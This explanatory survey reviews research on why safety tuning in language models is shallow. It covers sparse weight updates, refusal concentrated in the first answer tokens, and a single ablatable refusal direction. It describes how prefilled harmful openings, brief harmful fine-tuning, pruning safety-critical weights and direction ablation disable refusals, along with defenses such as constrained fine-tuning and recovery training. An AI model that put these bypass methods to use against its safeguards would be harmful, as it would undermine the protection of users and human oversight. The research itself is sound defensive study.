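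Suppose a model has written "She drank a cup of". If changing a weight makes "tea" and "coffee" more likely by the same factor, it barely affects the choice between them, so the weight's Fisher information $F_i$ is small here. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many weights behave this way on text the model assigns high probability. In a test on mathematics, they trained only the 0.1% of weights with the highest Fisher information and obtained 85% of the improvement from full training. They add that other small sets of weights might also support learning.

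Small gradients still aren't zero, and much of the remaining reason that weights stay unchanged is the way computers store numbers. Most open models use bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its own size before its bfloat16 value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so the weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction. They found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value.

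Many training programs keep a more precise master copy of the weights, in which small updates can add up. Without one, those updates are lost. In Altaf's first round of runs, which stored the weights in bfloat16, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. After Altaf switched to the more precise float32 format, almost all of them changed.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this explanation most directly in *RL's Razor*. They repeated the training in float32 and obtained a model that performed identically, with no sparsity in its update. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate so that more steps were large enough to register. They also recounted the changed weights with a test suited to bfloat16, and found that reinforcement learning still left far more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than SFT did (0.6% to 18.8%).

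The weight changes that survive rounding tend to recur in the same places across training runs. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different random seeds, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. Changes from a DPO run and a run that used different data and another algorithm, PRIME, also overlapped more than expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues found a similar excess of overlap among five reinforcement learning runs that began from the same model.

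Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern in three steps. Learning from the model's own answers keeps each update small, the structure left by pretraining steers the update toward certain weights, and rounding hides the smallest changes elsewhere. To test the second step, they rotated the weight matrices of some layers without changing the model's outputs. In those layers, the overlap between the weights that changed and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance, while it stayed high in the other layers. But the test doesn't fully separate the effect of pretraining from that of rounding, because rotation also changes which weights are small, and changes to small weights are more likely to survive rounding in bfloat16.

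In a more informative experiment, they froze some weights and trained the rest. When they trained only the principal weights, the ones that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions, the model learned poorly. Training mostly the other weights, about 70% of the total, gave nearly the same result as full training. Updates also avoided the principal weights in two Llama 3 models tuned with DPO and SimPO, so the pattern extends to preference tuning.

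The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also affects how many weights change. The usual choice, AdamW, enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) leaves them small. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with both. AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights, and its updates had an average rank of 88% of the maximum. SGD changed about 0.01% of the weights, and its updates had an average rank of 26% of the maximum. The two models still performed about equally well, with average test scores of 55.6% for AdamW and 55.8% for SGD.

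### Whether few changed weights mean localized safety

Suppose a base model already uses a million weights to compute a number that is high for burglary requests and low for others. Safety tuning might then need to change only one more weight, which connects that number to the word "cannot". The refusal would still depend on all million and one weights, so damage to any important part of the older computation could stop the model from refusing.

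Standard safety tuning may work through small weight changes that mainly affect unsafe inputs. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language in which some combinations of task and subject counted as unsafe. They compared SFT, DPO and unlearning, which trains a model away from unwanted answers. All three made only small changes to the feed-forward weights, and these changes moved unsafe inputs toward the weights' null space, the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zero. Safe and unsafe inputs then formed separate clusters, and the researchers found similar clusters in Llama chat models. The changed weights had little effect on inputs designed to get past the training, because the activations for those inputs were closer to those for safe inputs. The changes therefore worked only when the rest of the model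 represented unsafe inputs differently from safe ones.

A very small update can also change what refusals depend on. Altaf found that in OLMo 2 1B, the SFT update was 9.8% of the size of the weights, while the DPO update was under 0.5%. Yet in Labunets's ablation tests, the versions released after DPO relied on the refusal direction much more than the SFT version did.

Studies that disable parts of a finished model test localization more directly. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues used the two-ranking method from the previous section to identify about 3% of Llama-2-Chat's weights as important for safety but not for general ability. Setting these weights to zero raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, with little loss of accuracy on six general tests. Removing about 2.5% of the weight matrices'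 ranks, the components that each act along one direction, had a similar effect.

Llama-2-Chat's training included SFT, which usually changes most of a model's weights. Training can therefore change most weights even when removing a small set of them is enough to break refusal. Refusal can also depend on many weights after training that changed only a few.

Wei and colleagues also tried freezing the critical weights while fine-tuning the rest of the model, but this preserved safety only against minor modifications. They suggest that the fine-tuning created new pathways around the original mechanism. If so, the original model needed the critical weights to refuse, but keeping them intact wasn't enough to preserve refusal.

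Chen and colleagues (2025), the source of the 5% figure for neurons given earlier, looked for "safety neurons" instead of single weights. *NeuroBreak* (2025) presents a tool for finding such neurons and describes training only those neurons on refusals, in order to make a model harder to attack while preserving its general abilities. In both cases the rest of the model still runs alongside the chosen neurons and may still be necessary.

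More recent work has used localization to decide where to add refusals. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, ranked the output channels of the feed-forward blocks by their estimated effect on refusal, separately for crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content. They trained one copy of the model to refuse and another to comply, changing only the weights of the top-ranked channels, and added the difference between the two copies' weights to the original model. For crime, this raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B refused from 42.2% to 83.6%, and the share of harmless requests it refused from 1.2% to 2.6%. When all the channels could be edited, the model refused 86.0% of harmful requests but also 15.4% of harmless ones.

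The top 20% of channels were similar for all five kinds of harm. Kasliwal and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of categories as the number of channels in both sets divided by the number in either. This overlap averaged 0.571 and ranged from 0.540 to 0.609. On average, two sets share about 73% of their channels, compared with 20% by chance. They conclude that refusals of different harms rely on a largely shared network. But they ranked the channels using common collections of refusal and compliance phrases, so part of the overlap may come from channels that help produce those phrases whatever the request is about.

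Kasliwal and colleagues' control experiment also limits what the ranking can show. When they used the same procedure to edit the lowest-ranked channels, refusals of crime requests still rose from 42.2% to 65.0% in Llama and from 34.8% to 79.8% in Gemma 3 4B, compared with 90.8% in Gemma after editing the top-ranked channels. Developers can evidently add refusals by editing parts of a model that contributed little to refusal before, so an edit can work somewhere other than where the original behavior was stored. The researchers also caution that their method may miss redundant pathways.

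The locations also differ. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top-ranked channels were concentrated in the first few layers and the last one. Mukherjee and colleagues found changed weights at similar rates throughout their models, while *Sparsity Curse* found most changed weights in the middle layers. These results are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different models and Kasliwal and colleagues looked only at feed-forward channels. There is also no reason to expect the locations to match, since a channel can be important for refusal without having changed during safety tuning.

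The changed weights account for the whole difference between the model before and after safety tuning, because restoring their old values would restore the old model. But they produce that difference only in combination with the weights that stayed the same. A sparse update therefore shows what training changed, but doesn't show how much of the model a refusal depends on. To find that out, researchers have to disable parts of the tuned model, including parts that safety tuning never changed.

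## Why standard tuning concentrates safety in the first words of an answer

Comparing a model before and after safety tuning shows which words and which weights changed. Qi and colleagues described shallow safety alignment, in which tuning mostly changes how likely the model is to begin with a refusal, and the rest of the answer follows from that beginning.

### The refusal-prefix shortcut

Tuned models tend to refuse in the same few ways. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 1.1 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues then started the answers of two base models with phrases like these and let the models continue. The base models had no safety tuning, but they gave far fewer harmful answers:

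| Opening given to the base model | Harmful answers, Llama-2 7B | Harmful answers, Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the last opening, the Gemma base model was about as safe as the tuned Gemma, which gave harmful answers to 2.1% of the requests when no opening was supplied. Base models learn in pretraining that text beginning with an apology and a refusal rarely goes on to help. Safety tuning can therefore take a shortcut by making the model more likely to open with a refusal, without changing how it continues after that.

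The KL curves described earlier suggest that real models took the shortcut. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was concentrated in the first few tokens of the harmful answers written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards.

Behavioral tests support this. When Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply began with five tokens of a harmful answer, the model gave harmful help 42.1% of the time. The rate was 51.5% after ten tokens, 56.1% after twenty and 57.0% after forty, so most of the effect came from the first five. The model still gave no harmful help in 43% of cases after forty tokens, so some of its safety may extend beyond the opening, though even the untuned base model didn't answer every request harmfully.

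Part of the pattern may have little to do with safety. Lin and colleagues, whom Qi and colleagues cite, found that the differences between base and tuned models also fade as ordinary answers go on. The first words of any answer set its format and tone, and later words tend to stay consistent with them.

### How training produces the pattern

In SFT, the model imitates answers that people wrote or approved. People don't naturally start a burglary guide and then refuse to finish it, so the examples never show the model how to stop partway through a harmful answer.

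RLHF trains the model on its own answers. Early in training, some may begin harmfully and receive a low reward, which makes such beginnings rarer. Once the model almost always opens with a refusal, it produces hardly any harmful continuations for the reward model to penalize. If one answer in 10,000 still began harmfully, the 31,000 prompts in the last stage of InstructGPT's training would yield about three such answers, even if every prompt were harmful.

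DPO can also concentrate safety in the first token, even though its training pairs can include complete harmful answers. A model can make a whole harmful answer unlikely just by making its first token unlikely. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, the first harmful token has a probability of zero, but the rest of the answer is certain once that token is present. The loss is as low as if the model made every token of the harmful answer unlikely.

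This shows that DPO can take the shortcut. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* offers a reason why it would, which also applies to SFT. The reason is that tokens the model already predicts confidently provide little training signal. If the model gives a training token the probability $p$, SFT pushes up that token's score with a strength of $1-p$. The push is 0.95 for the first word of a refusal if that word has a probability of 5%, but only 0.01 for a later word that the base model predicts with 99% confidence.

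The proof assumes that the base model predicts every later token with near certainty. The paper tested this on 256 harmful requests with Llama-2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In both refusals and harmful answers, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but leveled off at around 0.5. At that probability the push is half its maximum, so the theory may explain why early tokens change most, but it doesn't show that later ones can't change.

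Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts from the reward instead. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that position $t$ contributes the following to the gradient of expected harm:

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance is zero if the choice of token at position $t$ has no effect on the expected harm. Suppose a model opens either with "I", which always leads to a refusal, or with "Sure", which always leads to harmful help. The first word then determines the expected harm, and the tenth word can't change it, so training gives no signal at the tenth word. Young calls the last position that affects harm the "harm horizon" and proves that the gradient is zero beyond it.

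Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well or long developers train. That conclusion depends on the early tokens fully determining whether the answer is harmful. If a model sometimes starts with "Sure" and then refuses, its later words still affect the harm and training can reinforce the refusal, although it gets few chances to do so if the model rarely says "Sure". Young proposes an objective that rewards recovery at every position, which is close to what training on recovery examples does.

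The theory also suggests that KL divergence at late positions may be an unreliable measure of safety. A model uses the same weights at every position, so an update that changes the first word also changes later predictions. Young shows that beyond the harm horizon these later changes are unrelated to harm. A tuned model could therefore differ from its base model at the fiftieth token without being any more likely to refuse there. Young proposes measuring both the divergence and the probability of refusal words after harmful text.

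Bach, Nguyen and colleagues offer a third explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They argue that the training signal weakens over the course of an answer because later tokens depend on longer stretches of earlier text. They also found that the tokens the base model favored more than the tuned model did were mostly punctuation marks, line breaks and common words, which suggests that much of the difference between the two models is stylistic.

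The researchers' most useful evidence comes from an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. At every step of an answer, they lowered the scores of the tokens that the base model favored, which kept the tuned model's predictions far from the base model's. After a harmful opening of four tokens, the rate of harmful answers fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell only from 68.0% to 66.8%. Evidently, the tuned model had continued harmful answers partly because its predictions after the opening resembled the base model's.

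### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

If safety depends mostly on the first few tokens, further training should be able to remove it by changing the model's predictions there. Qi and colleagues checked this in the run described earlier, in which six gradient steps on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-answer rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. The safety-tuned model initially gave harmful openings a very low probability, so the loss and gradients were largest at the first tokens, where the model's predictions also changed most.

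The researchers then designed a fine-tuning loss that resists changes at chosen positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the safety-tuned model before fine-tuning, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary SFT gradient for each token multiplied by a weight:

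$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+r_t^{\,\beta_t}}, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

At the start $r_t$ is 1, so the weight is 1 and the model learns as usual. As the token becomes more likely than it originally was, the weight shrinks. Once its probability has quadrupled, the weight is 0.93 if $\beta_t$ is 0.1, but 0.12 if $\beta_t$ is 2. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all the others. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning with the ordinary and the constrained loss:

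| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger (tested with the trigger) | 90.9 | 10.9 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
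| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The models still got most of the benefit of training on the harmless data. The largest loss was in mathematics, where Llama-2 scored 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it. Gemma scored about the same either way.

This is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the KL curves, because the researchers changed the treatment of five tokens and most of the damage disappeared. But the models began their own answers in these tests, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning had made the later parts of a harmful answer more likely. A refusal at the start would hide such a change. The constraint also protects a model only if the people training the model use it. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could apply it, but someone who has the weights can go back to the ordinary loss.

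### Newer models

Llama-2 dates from 2023, but later models seem to have the same problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bach and colleagues measured a KL divergence of about 1.8 at the start of the answer and about 0.5 by the twentieth token. They also started the replies of four chat models with harmful openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful answers 23.0% of the time, compared with 85.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 90.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 96.1% for Qwen 3 8B. Of Qwen 3's 384 answers, 145 included explicit safety considerations, but 136 of those were still harmful.

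Larger and more closely guarded models show the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, the refusal rates of several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after 25 harmful tokens. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens. The test searched the next 50 tokens for typical refusal phrases, so it would have missed a model that changed the subject or refused later. The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and developers may have trained later ones differently.

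Protecting the beginning of an answer may not be enough. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B usually kept producing harmful text once it appeared partway through a refusal. The paper concludes that models need to learn to stop producing harmful text wherever it occurs in an answer.

Safety doesn't have to be concentrated in the first tokens. The training methods in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* and *SAVeR$^2$*, described earlier, changed the model's predictions well beyond the opening. *ShallowDefend* instead deliberately keeps safety concentrated, on the theory that relying on a few decisive tokens is acceptable if they are harder to bypass than a refusal phrase.

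A model whose refusals are shallow can still carry information about whether its answer is harmful. In the *Any-Depth Alignment* experiment with inserted template tokens, a linear classifier on the activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5% accuracy, and it did worse on the activations at the last word the model had written. When Claude Sonnet 4 continued from the inserted tokens, it refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. Standard tuning teaches a model to refuse immediately after the template tokens, and they seem to trigger the refusal wherever they appear. Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction at these same token positions.

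## Why refusal often depends on a single direction after standard tuning

The template tokens come after the user's request and just before the answer, so the activations there can reflect the whole request and help determine the first word. Arditi and colleagues examined these activations in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model largely stopped refusing harmful requests when they removed one direction from its activations. Other researchers have since found more directions that affect refusal. Labunets has suggested that models come to depend on one direction because the refusals they are trained on begin in similar ways.

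### The original finding

Arditi and colleagues tested removing the direction on 100 harmful requests and adding it on 100 harmless ones. They classified the Qwen and Yi models as trained for safety with fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models as trained for it with preference optimization. Refusal depended on a single direction in both groups, so a model can apparently acquire such a direction without preference tuning.

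Removing the direction had little effect on most general abilities. The table gives the change in test scores, in percentage points, for the largest model of each family:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
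| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Only scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in every case. Its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse. Part of the drop may also come from an imprecise estimate of the direction. When Wollschläger and colleagues used optimization to find directions, the drop was 40% smaller on average.

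Some models could still refuse after the direction was removed. On a second set of harmful requests, the altered Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers 4.4% of the time with its standard system prompt and 62.9% without it. The rates for Qwen 72B were 78.0% with its system prompt and 79.2% without it. Llama-2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's doesn't, though Arditi and colleagues found signs that the wording alone doesn't explain the gap. Llama-2 apparently had some other way to refuse when its prompt included safety guidelines.

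### Several directions with similar effects

Wollschläger and colleagues found their refusal cones by starting from random vectors and adjusting them to meet three goals. Adding a vector should make the model refuse harmless requests, removing it should make the model answer harmful ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations are longer (5,120 numbers in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model). The researchers used the difference-in-means direction to generate the example answers for this training, and they acknowledge that optimizing every direction on the same examples may have limited the search.

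In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the directions for different kinds of refusal were typically about 53 to 66 degrees apart (cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6). Yet adding any of them to Gemma 2 9B made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model word its refusals. One led it to stress that it isn't human, and another produced short expressions of confusion.

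To explain this, the paper uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Different kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, and each kind also had some of its own. The directions could therefore be different mixtures of largely the same features. The similar refusal rates are weaker evidence for this, because the steering was strong enough to bring nearly every rate close to 100%, where differences would be hard to see.

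Removing directions gave less uniform results. The paper computed one direction from requests of all 11 kinds. On a mixed set of harmful requests, removing it eliminated 87.1% of refusals in Qwen 7B, 69.5% in Llama 3 8B and 81.1% in Gemma 2 9B. Removing a direction computed from a single kind of request eliminated far fewer, at most 14.1% in Gemma. Removing the core safety direction eliminated only 1.8% in Gemma, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that this suppressed most safety refusals. At the least, the requests used to compute a direction can determine whether refusal appears to depend on it.

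Even so, the additional directions often fail to keep a model safe. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) removed the difference-in-means direction from four ordinary chat models, and the attack success rate rose sharply in all four. They conclude that whatever redundancy these models have doesn't work in practice. Weak backup mechanisms may still exist. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites Prakash and colleagues, who found refusal features that stay inactive until other features are suppressed.

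### Recognizing harm is separate from refusing

A model could recognize harm in many ways and still depend on one direction to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. They collected harmful requests that a model had wrongly accepted and harmless ones that it had wrongly refused. For the wrongly accepted requests, activations at the last token of the user's message resembled those for other harmful requests, while activations at the last token of the chat template resembled those for other accepted requests. The first position therefore seems to reflect harmfulness, and the second whether the model will refuse. According to slides by Zhao and colleagues, the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

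Adding either direction can make a model refuse, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They showed the model a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, and asked whether the request could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

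On LessWrong, a reader of the research summary *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction seems mostly to carry the signal for producing refusal words. If so, the single direction may have more to do with how answers begin than with any judgment about the request.

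The summary also reports that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal representation of harmfulness. Refusal may therefore be fragile because the model's recognition of harm affects its answer through a narrow connection. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method intended to strengthen this connection by coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions.

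### From detection to refusal

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the attention heads that make this connection, using harmful requests and topics censored in China. Frank paired 120 sensitive prompts with similar ordinary ones and swapped the activations of single heads between the prompts in each pair. In Qwen3 8B, which has 1,152 heads, a head in layer 17 stood out among the ten tested this way. Swapping it accounted for only about 1% of the measured difference, and it ranked 292nd by direct contribution to the output. But disabling it weakened the contributions of five of six later heads.

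Frank calls the early head a gate and the later ones amplifiers. Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B had a similar arrangement in other layers. Disabling the gate weakened three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma. But the gate doesn't control refusal by itself. Human raters found that Phi-4-mini refused all 33 requests normally, 32 after an intervention on the gate, and only 8 after an intervention on ten heads in several layers. In Gemma, an intervention on a group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29, so the internal pattern doesn't always predict behavior.

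These results are compatible with a single refusal direction. If many heads contribute to refusal along the same direction, removing that direction cancels all their contributions at once, even though no single head is essential. This does not explain why the contributions point the same way.

### How a repeated first word could create the direction

Labunets proposes that the refusals used in training are part of the answer. Suppose a developer trains a model on harmful requests paired with refusals that all begin with "I". Let $h$ be the last-layer activation just before the first word. The model has an output vector $w_k$ for each token $k$ in its vocabulary, and the token's score increases as $h$ points more along $w_k$. If $p_k$ is the probability the model currently gives to token $k$, and $r$ is the first token of the training refusal, the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to $h$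 is

$$g = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_r.$$

Gradient descent pushes $h$ toward $w_r$ and away from the average output vector of the words the model currently expects. Suppose $w_r$ is the vector for "I" and equals $(2, 0)$, while the vector for "Sure" is $(0, 1)$ and the one for "First" is $(0, -1)$. A request that the model was certain to answer with "Sure" then pushes $h$ by $(2, -1)$, and one that it was certain to answer with "First" pushes $h$ by $(2, 1)$. These two pushes average to $(2, 0)$, which points toward "I". Over thousands of examples, this shared push could become the refusal direction.

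The strength of this effect should depend on how often the refusals start with the same token. Labunets puts the first tokens of $N$ refusals into a matrix $E_r$ with one row per refusal and one column per vocabulary token. Each row has a 1 in the column of its first token and zeros elsewhere. If token $k$ occurs $c_k$ times, the singular values of the matrix are the square roots of these counts. Its stable rank is therefore

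$$\text{sr}(E_r) = \frac{N}{c_{\max}} = \frac{1}{f_{\max}},$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the number of refusals that begin with the commonest first token and $f_{\max}$ is their share of the total. For 100 refusals that all start alike, the stable rank is $100/100 = 1$. If 50 start with one token, 25 with a second and 25 with a third, it is $100/50 = 2$.

The stable rank depends only on the share of refusals that use the most common opening, so adding a few unusual refusals barely raises it. If 90 of 100 refusals start alike and the other ten all start differently, the stable rank is only 1.11. In Qi and colleagues' test, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers opened with a phrase starting with "I". If its training refusals were as uniform, their stable rank was at most 1.04.

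The lemma describes the training targets, and the model could still spread their effect over more directions. The gradient also depends on the words the model already expects, and it changes as it passes back through the layers. Labunets proves that a layer that transforms all examples by the same well-behaved matrix can change the stable rank only within limits. Real layers transform each example differently, so Labunets also measured the stable rank of the gradients in OLMo 2 1B, a 16-layer model. As the training targets became more varied, the stable rank rose in both the last layer and the middle ones. It was about twice as high in the middle layers, where removing the refusal direction works best.

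Labunets took small training steps on single examples and recorded how the activations moved. Training on refusals moved them along the refusal direction, while training on harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The changes had a stable rank about as low as that of the refusal activations. In the middle layers, though, the main axis of the changes only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56.

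The match has another possible explanation. Labunets took these steps in a finished chat model that already refused through this direction, and further training on refusals might strengthen that mechanism wherever it came from. To see how the direction first formed, researchers would need to follow it from the start of safety training.

### When the direction appears

The released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B show roughly how this dependence develops during training. Labunets found no working refusal direction in the base model, but that model rarely refused, so ablation had few refusals to remove. A working direction was present after SFT, and the checkpoints released after DPO and later stages depended on it much more.

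Stable rank doesn't explain this increase, because the refusal activations of the SFT copy and the later copies had similar stable ranks. Labunets's derivation covers only SFT, so it can't show whether DPO was responsible. Comparing the copies can't show this either, because they also differ in their training data and number of updates.

Other base models may already contain a usable refusal direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took one from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and added it to a version trained with SFT, which then refused 85% of inputs. The base model refused fewer with the same direction added. Kissane and colleagues, cited in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that base models refuse a substantial share of requests. In such models, safety training may amplify a direction that pretraining created, though uniform refusals could still affect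 how much the model relies on it.

### Training with 1 to 16 refusal openings

Labunets first tested the effect of varied openings without training the model, using nine sets of 80 harmful requests that OLMo 2 1B refused. Depending on the set, the refusals paired with these requests in the dataset had between 1 and 16 different first tokens. Sets with more openings had refusal activations with a higher stable rank, and ablation removed slightly fewer of their refusals. But the sets contained different requests, so the topics of the requests may have contributed to the difference.

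In the second experiment, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions that it normally answered. Every run used the same questions, but the refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, each about equally common. To compare models with similar behavior, Labunets selected the first copy in each run that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more first tokens, the stable rank of the refusal activations rose and ablation removed fewer refusals.

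Labunets followed two of the runs further. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings (22 fewer refusals on 40 questions) and by at most 37.5 points with 16 openings (15 fewer). The effect was largest soon after the model began to refuse and shrank as training continued, so the length of training may matter as well as the variety of the refusals.

The results are hard to generalize to normal safety training for several reasons. The model was small and already had a refusal direction when the runs began. The chemistry questions were harmless, so the model could learn to refuse them without recognizing harm. Labunets also computed each direction from the same questions used to test it, and removed only one direction at a time. Sixteen openings might spread refusal over a few directions that someone could remove together. Labunets therefore considers varied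 refusals one way to harden a model, but probably not a complete defense. The account may not apply to models that reason before answering, since their first word usually begins the reasoning.

### Refusal itself or uniform training data

Refusal probably doesn't inherently depend on a single direction. Models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, several independent directions can affect whether they refuse, and in Labunets's runs, how strongly refusal depended on one direction changed with the training data. Uniform refusals plausibly explain why standard tuning makes one direction so important, but the causal evidence comes from one small model.

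Shared opening words are probably not the whole explanation. Some refusals still disappeared when Labunets removed one direction from the model trained with 16 openings. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also found that refusals given for very different reasons shared a large common component, although many of them may have started with the same few words. A model has to either answer or decline, whatever words it uses, and a shared signal may be an easy way to make that choice.

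A more decisive experiment would train several copies of one base model on the same harmful requests, varying only how the refusals begin. Researchers would match the copies' refusal rates, then remove one direction from each, and then several together. If the copies trained on varied refusals still refused after both removals, uniform data would be the main cause of refusal's dependence on a single direction. If they still refused only after the first, varied openings would only have increased the number of directions someone has to remove to stop the refusals.

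## Training models to recover from a harmful start

Labunets varied the first words of the training refusals, but each refusal still came right after the request. Such training includes no examples of a model stopping partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues tried to fix this with safety recovery examples.

### How a recovery example is built

Each example joins a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer and a refusal. Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests, most of them from an existing red-teaming collection. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals. A copy of the model that had lost its safety through fine-tuning wrote the harmful answers. The finished text has this form:

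| Part | Content | Does training make it more likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Request $x$ | A harmful request | No |
| Opening $h_{\le k}$ | The first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer | No |
| Refusal $r$ | "I cannot fulfill your request..." | Yes |

The refusal can interrupt the opening in the middle of a sentence, so the text isn't always coherent English.

The length of the opening varies. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100, with every length equally likely. Training then minimizes

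$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely after the request and the opening. The second term preserves the model's usefulness, where $x'$ is an ordinary instruction from the public Alpaca dataset and $y'$ is the original model's answer to it. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and put 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones in each batch.

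Suppose a model gives the first word of a refusal a 98% probability right after the request, but only 0.01% after fifty tokens of a harmful answer. The loss on that word is 0.02 in the first case and 9.2 in the second, so training mostly changes what the model does after the harmful opening.

### Results on Llama-2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues applied this training to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat. The KL divergence from the base model became much higher at the later tokens of harmful answers, and harmful answers became rarer in every test:

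| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
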